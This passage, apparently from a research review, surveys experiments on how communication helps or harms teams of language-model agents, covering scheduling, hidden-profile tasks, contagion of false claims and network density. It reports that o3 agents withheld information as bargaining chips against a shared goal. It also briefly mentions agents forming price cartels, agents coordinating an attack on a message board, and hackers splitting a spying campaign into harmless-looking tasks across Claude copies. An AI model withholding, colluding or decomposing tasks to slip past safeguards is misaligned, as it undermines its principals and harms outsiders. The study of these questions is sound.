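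The notes can explain why silence did little harm, but not why talking made Opus 5 worse. Missing facts were only part of its problem. For 80% of the urgent patients that talking Opus 5 teams failed in the scattered scenarios, a single agent had all the facts by the end. In 57% of cases, the agent that last acted for the patient had all the facts when it did so. The agents often booked such patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages may also have taken up their time while the calendar was changing, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

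New instructions solved most of the problem without removing the channel. They required every agent not to send urgent patients away with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even if it came from someone else's call, and to book before messaging a colleague or doing anything else. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then beat their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators hadn't received these instructions and might have improved with them too.

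The most useful instruction may differ between the two models. For Opus 5, all three combinations of rules that Paliskara and colleagues tried came within two points of each other, and all included the rule about same-day visits. Sonnet 5 gained more from a rule to act on the information it received. It reached 91.8% with that rule and 82.9% when a rule against searching too long for a free slot replaced it.

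### Orders that go out before the message arrives

A message also has to arrive before the receiver acts. In the last of the four settings, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people put together a joint food order or booking. One person in each group has an unusual request, which usually affects what the others can have. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease doesn't want his colleagues to spend their $92 budget on special gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes are enough. An order that respects his wish costs $91.90, which leaves almost no room for mistakes. His request appears only in notes that his own assistant can read.

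Silent teams rarely honoured the request. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as talking teams. In 94% to 99% of the talking teams that placed an order, the agent that placed the order either was sent the request or was acting for the person who made the request. But the request reached that agent before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. When it did, the order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't.

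Paliskara and colleagues reran the two Claude models' failed orders with a guard that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. With the guard, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 orders succeeded. Without any change, 46% and 30% succeeded on a rerun, so the guard itself added 27 and 32 percentage points. Letting only one lead agent check out did no better than an unchanged rerun.

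### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

A group may never discuss the fact it needs, even when it has time and a working channel. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose a candidate for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information. But when each member had only some of the facts in that candidate's favour, most groups chose someone else, even though the members together knew enough to choose correctly.

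Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. The facts known to everyone favour the wrong option, and the facts that would correct this are spread among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups spend much more time on information they all share than on what only one member knows. Members get agreement when they repeat a shared fact, and someone with a unique fact may not realise that the others lack it.

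*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for testing language models. In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people during a flood. They all know about a town with shelter, reachable through a tunnel; a city with well-supplied hotels, across a bridge; and a less comfortable school on a hill. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill.

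Each agent also has one fact of its own. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, but the agents don't know that they have different information.

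Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion still helped, since agents were right at most 22% of the time beforehand. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5% through discussion, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the initial score and the score with all the facts for people, and about a third for GPT-4.1.

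More discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 11% after five rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. The margins of error are large enough that the final drop may be due to chance. Talking raised scores by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had only five tasks each. Telling one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

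Li and colleagues tested where the process broke down by making every agent put all its facts into its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, and had failed earlier because they didn't share them. Simply asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with a score of 47% on the three original tasks.

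Agents can do well without disclosing everything. In a shorter procedure, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. The three models that used it scored between 73% and 80% on the same 18 tasks.

The tasks are deliberately misleading, and most came from a program that kept only those where agents failed without each other's facts. The 30% average therefore doesn't measure how often real teams miss the right answer. If the facts everyone has usually favor the right answer, a team can choose well without sharing the rest.

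### Data that agents receive but don't combine

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis in *SILO-BENCH*. They split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents chose what to send and to whom, and each had to give the complete answer. The agents often organised themselves sensibly; when looking for the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. Even so, the best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded only 36.9% of the time on average.

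Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent to separate the effect of coordination from the difficulty of the task. On the tasks where any agent may need data from any other, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time with the amount of data meant for two agents, while two agents succeeded 41% of the time. With the amount meant for 50 agents, the success rate was 27% for the single copy and 0% for the team. The single agent also got worse because larger teams had more data to process.

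Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it, whereas HiddenBench suggests that agents can combine information but don't exchange it. The two tests differ in what the agents know about each other. An agent that has a twentieth of a list knows that the others have the rest and can ask for it, while an agent in a hidden-profile task isn't told that the others have information it lacks.

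The evidence for Liu and colleagues' diagnosis is also mixed. They rely partly on many wrong answers being nearly right. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for nearly right answers and 62% for fully right ones. But an agent that missed a few numbers can also come close to the correct total, so a near miss doesn't prove that it had all the data.

Their review of individual runs gives more direct evidence. In 29% of the runs they classified, agents received all the information and still calculated wrongly. In 37%, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. Some runs had both problems. One agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. DeepSeek agents also sent fewer messages per colleague in larger teams, from 2.8 in teams of two to 0.14 in teams of 100. Too little communication was therefore probably still part of the problem,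 even though agents sent plenty of messages in this test.

### Unwilling or unable to share

An agent may also know that another needs its information and keep it anyway. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with a game in which agents lose nothing by sharing. Ten copies of a model start with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who has what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit, and a sender keeps a copy of what it sends. Only the agent that submits a task earns money for it, but all ten are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

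A simple program that always asks, always answers and submits immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%.

Low scores could mean that agents wouldn't share or that they couldn't manage the game. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If a program makes all the requests, agents that still do badly are failing to answer them. If a program answers every request truthfully, agents that still do badly are failing to ask or to submit. The table gives the results as a share of the program's score.

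| Model | Agents ask and answer | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The first three models played almost perfectly once they no longer had to answer requests, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that they had been withholding information. GPT-4.1-mini did badly either way, so it had trouble with the game itself.

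Other evidence supports this for o3. About 39% of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it to bargain, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus for each piece of information they shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum.

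The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is weaker. In the ordinary game, it answered 95% of the requests it received. Its score fell from 50% to 17% only when a program started making the requests. That program asked every holder for every missing piece in each round, so o3-mini may have had trouble with the number of requests. The test shows that the failure was in answering requests, but it can't always show whether an agent was unwilling or overloaded.

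Clear instructions raised output more than the bonus did for every model except o3. GPT-5-mini doubled its output when told to request everything it needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately. Hiding other agents' earnings and each agent's own past notes more than doubled the output of GPT-4.1-mini but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 15%.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its score, but with eight models, they could have detected only a very strong correlation. All eight models also date from 2025. The results show that a free channel and a shared goal don't guarantee that agents will share information, but they don't show whether current models still withhold it.

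### Promises of restraint

Sharing is harder when it lowers the agent's own payoff. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by taking more or contributing less, but all of them lose if everyone does so. In theory, talking doesn't help when agents face the dilemma only once, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff will promise restraint and then break the promise. Most of the students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma made and broke such promises.

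People usually cooperate much more when they can talk to each other. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't.

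Balliet also found that the effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion, at 1.21 standard deviations, than for written messages, at 0.46. This may be one reason Charness's written slips made so little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Language-model agents usually exchange only text, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for them, if results on people apply to them at all.

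GovSim is still the most direct evidence on models. Its agents fish a shared lake, and overuse rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion between them. *Worse Together* tests newer models with a shared token budget, which creates a similar temptation because each agent serves its own user by taking more. Opus 5 teams did more than four times as well when they could talk. But messages also let them share information and set priorities, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from promises of restraint.

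When agents meet repeatedly, talk can help even if they care only about themselves. Suppose four of the five agents in GovSim keep to the sustainable catch of 10 tons each. The fifth could then take the other 60 tons in the lake at once and end the fishing for good. If the fishing has no fixed end and δ is the monthly discount factor, restraint is the better choice as long as

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, which means δ ≥ 5/6.

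But if an agent expects the other four to empty the lake this month, it does best to take what it can too. So patient agents can either preserve the lake or destroy it, and without messages, each has to guess which outcome the others expect. Discussion lets them settle on restraint without changing anyone's payoffs.

Sellers who want to keep prices high must meet the same kind of condition, so a communication channel that lets fishing agents avoid overfishing a lake could also let pricing agents form a cartel.

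## Is there a best amount of communication?

Too little communication leaves agents without evidence they need, and too much can spread mistakes and use up their time. These problems suggest, but don't prove, that results improve with more communication up to a peak and then get worse.

Although communication has both benefits and harms, an intermediate amount is best only if the first links between agents do more good than harm and the last ones do more harm than good. If every link does more good than harm, all the agents should talk to each other, and if every link does more harm than good, none should. The experiments described so far include examples close to both extremes. In Han and colleagues' fact-checking groups, GPT-4o agents were most accurate when each heard from all six others, while most teams in the clinic did at least as well without messages as with them.

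### A minimum for accuracy and a maximum for safety

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use a mathematical model to argue for a middle range. In the model, agents need a minimum number of links to be accurate, but false claims spread when the number of links exceeds a maximum.

The minimum comes from majority voting. Suppose each agent has one piece of evidence on a yes-or-no question, which points to the right answer with probability *p*. It also receives one piece from each of its *k* neighbours, then follows the majority of all *k* + 1, tossing a coin if they tie. If the pieces are independent and *p* is above one half, each additional pair of neighbours makes the agent more accurate, though by less each time. An odd number of neighbours is no better than the even number just below it, because the extra neighbour can only create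 ties. With *p* at 0.65, an agent is right 65% of the time alone, 72% with two neighbours, 76% with four and 90% with 16. *k*\* is the smallest number of neighbours that reaches the operator's target, so it is 16 for a target of 90%.

The maximum comes from the mathematics of epidemics. An agent that receives a false claim may reject it or start repeating it as true, and an agent that repeats it may later correct itself. Let τ be the average number of times that an agent passes the claim to any one neighbour before it stops. Let *q* be the chance that a neighbour who receives the claim starts repeating it too. If every agent has *k* neighbours, each agent that repeats the claim gets an average of

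*R* = *qτk*

others to repeat it. If *R* is below 1, each generation of believers is smaller than the last and the claim dies out. If *R* is above 1, the number of believers tends to grow at first. A group therefore meets both requirements if

*k*\* ≤ *k* < 1/(*qτ*).

Niu and colleagues work through an example with 32 agents, *p* at 0.65, a target of 90% and τ at 0.12.

| Chance of repeating the claim (*q*) | Neighbours must stay below | Usable number of neighbours |
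|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 (everyone) |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none |

At *q* = 2/3, no number of neighbours meets both requirements, so the operator has to change the agents instead. If the agents check claims more carefully and *q* falls to 1/3, any number from 16 to 24 works. Better evidence would also help. With *p* at 0.75, six neighbours are enough for 90% accuracy, so any number from 6 to 12 would work even at *q* = 2/3.

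Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the errors in the agents' evidence have a correlation of 0.1, all 32 agents together are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, by the formula for independent voters given earlier. Eight independent agents with *p* at 0.65 would be right only about 80% of the time, so even a fully connected group would probably miss the target.

The distribution of links matters as well as their number. If agents have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix replaces *k*. This eigenvalue is 2 for a ring of 32 agents and about 5.6 for a star of the same size, although the star has one fewer link. False claims can therefore spread much more easily through the star, where the central agent can pass them to everyone.

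The model gives a range of acceptable values but no single best one. At *q* = 1/3, going from 16 to 24 neighbours raises accuracy from 90% to 94% and *R* from 0.64 to 0.96. Which is better depends on how much worse a spreading falsehood is than an ordinary mistake. An operator satisfied with 90% should choose 16, because Niu and colleagues prove that, among networks that meet the accuracy target, none has a lower *R* than one where every agent has exactly *k*\* neighbours.

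The model also calculates accuracy as if no false claim were circulating, so its accuracy curve never falls. The upper limit exists only because the operator separately requires *R* to be below 1. Finding a true peak would require including the false claims in the evidence agents vote on.

The limit at *R* = 1 isn't sharp in a group this small either. Niu and colleagues simulated a claim spreading 500 times for each setting and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents repeated it. At *q* = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours, where *R* was below 1, and in 19.6% of runs with 30, where *R* was above 1. At *q* = 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%.

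### When each sender has a fixed budget

In the calculation so far, every new link increases the total number of times an agent passes on a claim. This fits a message board, where a post takes the same effort to write however many agents read it. But an agent may instead have a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours.

Suppose each agent can pass on a claim *b* times in total. With *k* neighbours, each neighbour receives it *b*/*k* times on average, so

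*R* = *q* × (*b*/*k*) × *k* = *qb*.

The number of neighbours an agent has doesn't change how many others it gets to repeat a claim, because an agent with twice as many neighbours reaches each of them half as often. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any pattern of links, as long as every agent can send to at least one other and all agents are equally likely to repeat what they receive.

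With a fixed budget, removing links therefore can't bring *R* below 1. The operator has to lower the budget or make agents less willing to repeat unchecked claims. The pattern of links can still affect how far a claim spreads before it dies out. In simulations that held *R* at 1.2, outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on how many neighbours each agent had.

The fixed budget may also affect accuracy, an effect the model does not include. An agent that divides its budget among more neighbours may not be able to give each of them its full evidence. The minimum number of neighbours could then rise, or adding links could stop helping.

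### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues tested part of the model with six copies of xAI's grok-4.3. They gave each copy two, four or all five of the others as neighbours, and planted a false claim in one copy. They used 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each copy had its own source with a stated reliability of 0.74 to 0.90, and false messages from other copies had a stated reliability of 0.80.

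When the first agent had two neighbours, an average of 0.667 of them adopted the false claim per question. The average was 1.333 with four neighbours and 1.667 with five. This was one-third of the neighbours in every arrangement, so more links spread the claim further only because more agents received it.

These numbers follow almost entirely from the experiment's design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and when the two were equal, it answered that it was unsure. Two of the six private sources had lower stated reliability (0.74 and 0.78) than the false message, and the experimenters rotated the sources evenly among the agents, so on average one-third of the neighbours had to adopt the claim. The experiment confirms that the model can follow a rule, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't measure how easily agents believe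 each other when nobody labels the messages with their reliability.

On 12 of the questions, the claim could keep spreading past the first agent's neighbours. It eventually reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. Niu and colleagues say their experiment gives no evidence of a best intermediate number of links. It couldn't have found one, because it measured the harm from extra links but not the benefit.

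A 2025 experiment by Xu Shen and others gives more direct evidence of a middle range. They replaced one agent's output with a right or wrong answer and traced the effect on the agents' final decision. Moderately sparse networks could suppress the errors while preserving useful information.

### Should researchers know less about each other's work?

Philosophers have asked the same question about scientists. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) describes four medical researchers who each use either an old treatment or a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, and using it gives them no information about the new one. Their initial estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it.

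Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get misleading results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four share the results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now think it is probably worse, so nobody tries it again and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56, so she would have tried the treatment again and might have corrected the error.

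The researchers shared honest evidence and drew the right conclusions from it. Sharing test results instead of choices lets a group recover from an information cascade, but here it makes the group stop too early, because no one produces new evidence once everyone becomes pessimistic.

Zollman simulated this on many networks. In each round, every agent used the treatment it thought better and learned from its own results and its neighbours'. Groups arranged in a ring settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results. Among networks of six agents, density predicted failure better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one would have split them in two. The five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links.

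These results suggest that the best amount of communication is closer to sparse than to moderate. Once there were enough links for a discovery to reach everyone, adding more tended to make the group faster but less accurate.

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, found a similar trade-off when agents search for solutions to a complex problem. Such a problem has many solutions that can't be improved by small changes, even though a very different solution would be better. In their simulation, agents copied others that were doing better. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because poorly connected agents explored more possibilities before settling on one.

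### How general is the advantage of sparse networks?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of less communication usually disappeared. Zollman had made the treatments extremely hard to tell apart, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. An agent that tries the better treatment on 1,000 patients will see a success rate below 50% almost half the time. If the true rate is 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time, so misleading results rarely convince the whole group.

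With ten agents each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less from sparse links. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

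Sparse links therefore improved accuracy only when the options were nearly equal, the group was small or each round brought little data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that groups should share less. Some agents could keep testing both options, or the group could require a certain amount of evidence before rejecting either. Either measure would keep the group from rejecting an option too early while letting everyone see all the data.

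In a simulation by Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes tried the option that looked worse. When they did so 5% of the time, rings, in which each agent communicates only with its two neighbours, did better than fully connected groups. At 35%, fully connected groups did better. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise. Developers can tell an AI agent to keep testing an unpopular option more easily than anyone can tell a scientist to, so there is less reason to limit communication between AI agents to preserve variety in what they test.

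Experiments on people have also produced conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), groups of 16 people searched for solutions to a complex problem in 256 online experiments. Well-connected groups did better, even though the problem had features that should have favoured sparsely connected groups. But in the 16 data-science competitions run for *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions.

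### What agents do with each other's messages

Part of the disagreement may come from how people and simulated agents use what they learn from others. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents on ten different networks. On complex problems, poorly connected groups did better when each agent looked at three others and copied the best solution, while well-connected groups did better when each agent copied the most common solution among the three. In both cases, agents copied a solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise kept searching alone.

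When agents copy the best solution, it spreads quickly, so a dense network can draw everyone to the same early success before anyone has found something better. Solutions spread more slowly when agents copy the most common one. This leaves agents more time to explore, so links that spread good solutions faster help more than they hurt. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that Mason and Watts's participants seem to have preferred solutions that several others used, which could explain why they benefited from more links.

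Barkoczi and Galesic also varied how many others each agent looked at. On complex problems, agents that copied the most common solution among three others did better in the long run than agents that copied the most common among nine, and better than agents that always searched alone. An intermediate number therefore worked best, though this was a simulation that tested only a few settings. But agents that copied the most common solution also did better in well-connected networks. So it can be best for each agent to consult only a few others at a time, in a network that spreads good solutions quickly.

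The content of the messages can matter as much as the rule for using them. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. An agent could copy a neighbour's solution or ask its neighbours to suggest improvements to its own. Denser networks lowered the group's average result when agents only copied, but raised it when they only asked for suggestions. Compared with working alone, copying on complex problems made the group's best solution worse, because fewer agents explored new areas, but it raised the average, because weaker agents adopted better solutions. In a dense network, groups could get the benefits of both methods by exchanging suggestions first and copying later.

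In an experiment with networks of 16 people, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015, *Facts and Figuring*) similarly found that dense clusters of links led people to gather more varied information but come up with less varied theories. A group may therefore need many links while it collects facts and fewer while its members work out what the facts mean. The hidden-profile experiments with language models are compatible with this idea, since groups did much better when every agent disclosed its facts at the start.

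### Teams with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six tests. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In silent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In debating teams, all the agents exchanged messages with each other. In coordinated teams, one agent divided the work among the others and checked their results. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let the other agents write to each other.

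The table gives average success rates on five of the tests.

| Test | Single agent | Silent team | Debating team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Teams did best on work they could divide. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three turns. A team might split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do.

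In Minecraft, splitting the task among several agents caused most of the losses, and communication made up for part of them. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordination, but the silent team had the lowest success rate, at 17%, while the teams that exchanged messages reached between 28% and 35%. In financial analysis, roughly three-quarters of the improvement over a single agent came from adding agents, since the silent team achieved that much without any messages.

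The comparison between silent and communicating teams still doesn't isolate the effect of messages, because the debating team reached a joint decision and the coordinator checked the others' work, while the silent team's outputs were only joined together. A silent team that voted might have done better. The sixth test, of work at a computer's command line, also doesn't fit the pattern. Silent teams scored 35% there, about the same as single agents, while coordinated teams scored 28%. But each system attempted only 20 tasks in that test, so the result is uncertain.

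The budgets may not have been equal in practice. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps and report that all the systems had the same allowance of reasoning tokens. They also report, however, that hybrid teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens. Hybrid teams must therefore have used several times as many tokens per task to do about as well, which makes it harder to attribute their results to communication.

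### Error amplification and the search for a peak

Kim and colleagues used records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, a measure they call error amplification. It is 1 for a single agent by definition, 4.4 for coordinated teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for debating teams and 17.2 for silent teams. Failure rates differed far less. Across all six tests, silent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

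Error amplification was highest in teams whose agents couldn't communicate, because no one checked their work before the outputs were combined. This is further evidence against blaming messages for the errors. Agents that couldn't communicate overlooked relevant facts in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents in coordinated teams. Communication did cause other errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, in 1.8% of cases in coordinated teams, 3.2% in debating teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The more complicated hybrid arrangement caused more of these errors, but the hybrid teams' overall success rate of 45% was not significantly below the coordinated teams' 46%.

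Kim and colleagues also describe a best range for coordination, in which a team takes about three to four times as many turns as a single agent. Only the debating and coordinated teams fall in this range. The silent teams fall below it and the hybrid teams above. The study didn't vary the amount of communication within one kind of team, so other differences between the teams could explain why this range looks best.

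Kim and colleagues also fit a curve to the number of messages per turn and conclude that the benefit levels off at about 0.39. But the three kinds of team that communicated averaged 0.24, 0.39 and 0.41 messages per turn, and three points are too few to establish a curve. The curve predicts a success rate of about 33% for the hybrid teams, which averaged 0.24, well below the 45% they achieved. In the larger statistical model, which accounted for the other measures, the number of messages had no significant effect.

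Another of their rules is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in software repairs and command-line work, but not for the office tasks, where debating teams improved slightly on a single agent's 63%. Kim and colleagues call the rule their most robust finding, but the result that passed their strictest statistical check shows only that teams do better on tests where single agents do better. The separate result that the benefit of adding agents shrinks didn't pass. The rule also concerns the number of agents, not how much a given team should communicate.

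The clearest peak in the study appeared when Kim and colleagues ran two Google models in groups of up to nine agents. Groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating groups running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. Larger groups exchange more messages, but each agent also gets a smaller share of the budget, so here too either could explain the decline.

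To find a best amount of communication, researchers would have to vary only the links or messages within otherwise identical teams. They would also have to measure accuracy and the spread of planted errors in the same runs, as Niu and colleagues recommend. A best amount would exist if adding links first improved the group's decisions and then let through enough errors to make them worse. That amount could still change with the task, or if the agents became better at checking what they read.

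## Limiting communication for safety: what, when, who, and who can read it

A designer who doesn't know the best amount of communication could start with none and add only what the task turns out to need. The argument for this default makes three claims:

1. A channel between agents raises some risks to third parties.
2. Most tasks need only part of what the channel can carry.
3. Designers can remove the rest at small cost.

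If all of them are true, an unrestricted channel exposes outsiders to risk for little benefit, so anyone who wants one should have to justify it.

### How well the argument holds up

Some channels clearly put third parties at risk. Sellers' agents can use messages to keep prices high, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises a more general concern, that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

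Other channels protect third parties. In one set of Zhu's matched runs, messages reduced rule violations by giving the executor facts it needed. Anthropic's agents that were sabotaging each other often stopped after exchanging notes. So a designer can't assume that removing a channel makes outsiders safer, and has to ask which harms the channel makes more likely and which it prevents.

Computer science offers some support for the claim that tasks need only part of a channel. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes the CALM theorem, by which a program that runs on several machines can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it never has to retract anything. For example, agents that add the security flaws they find to a shared list don't have to wait for each other, because the final list is the same whatever order they work in.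 Agents that book appointments have to coordinate, because each booking removes a slot that another agent may be about to offer.

Meiklejohn knew of no published work applying the theorem to language-model agents. The agents' mistakes would complicate applying it, because any false alarms in a list of flaws would have to be retracted. The theorem also concerns only waiting and agreement, and the agents still have to send their findings somewhere.

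The performance lost by removing a channel varies most from task to task. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* had agents pack shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle, a task where they can measure their own progress. Four communicating Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best agent working alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often can't tell whether they are getting closer, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts. Removing the channel there would not have hurt performance, provided that someone could tell which of the two attempts had succeeded. With the shared token budget described earlier, by contrast, Opus 5 teams achieved less than a quarter as much without messages as with them.

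The argument therefore supports starting with a narrow channel and testing wider ones, but it doesn't show that the narrow one will be enough.

### Why the best level for performance may not be the safest

Suppose *V*(*k*) is the value of the agents' work to their users when the agents have *k* units of communication, and *H*(*k*) is the harm to everyone else. An operator that considers only *V* increases *k* until *V* stops rising. Reducing *k* slightly from that peak barely lowers *V*. If *H* rises with *k*, the reduction also prevents some harm, so the best level for everyone together is below the peak.

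For example, let *V* be 10*k* − *k*² and *H* be 2*k*. Performance is highest at *k* = 5, where the users get 25, others lose 10 and the net benefit is 15. At *k* = 4, the users get 24 and others lose 8, so the net benefit rises to 16.

If messages mostly prevent harm, the best level of communication is above the level at which performance peaks. For example, if *H* = 12 − 2*k*, the net benefit rises from 23 at *k* = 5 to 24 at *k* = 6. Agents that warn each other about dangerous actions might therefore need to communicate more than is best for their performance alone.

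Performance tests are also likely to miss rare harms. If a channel leads to a serious incident in 1% of runs, an experiment with 50 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. The operator could then measure the channel's benefit quite accurately and still know nothing about its main harm.

### What agents send

A limit on message length can remove the information the task needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking a delivery. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent on its own can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. Sharing these estimates doesn't help, but the agents could settle the question in about as many words by telling each other the connector types.

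Chu and Shen measure what the percentages leave out. Let *Y* be the right answer, *P* the probabilities that the agents report and *U* all the facts they hold. The loss is

Δ = H(*Y* | *P*) − H(*Y* | *U*),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about *Y*. In the connector example, the percentages leave one full bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so Δ is one bit.

In a longer version of the task, the order and the product also had a capacity and a temperature rating. Passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60 cases, while combining the agents' probabilities gave it in 44. Always answering "no match" would have done about as well as combining the probabilities, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations match under the task's rules.

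Percentages are enough when the agents hold independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose three agents are checking a machine. All of them know of an inspection that puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1, and each also has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, so the agents report odds of 7, 7 and 9/7 to 1. Multiplying these gives 63, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the repetition:

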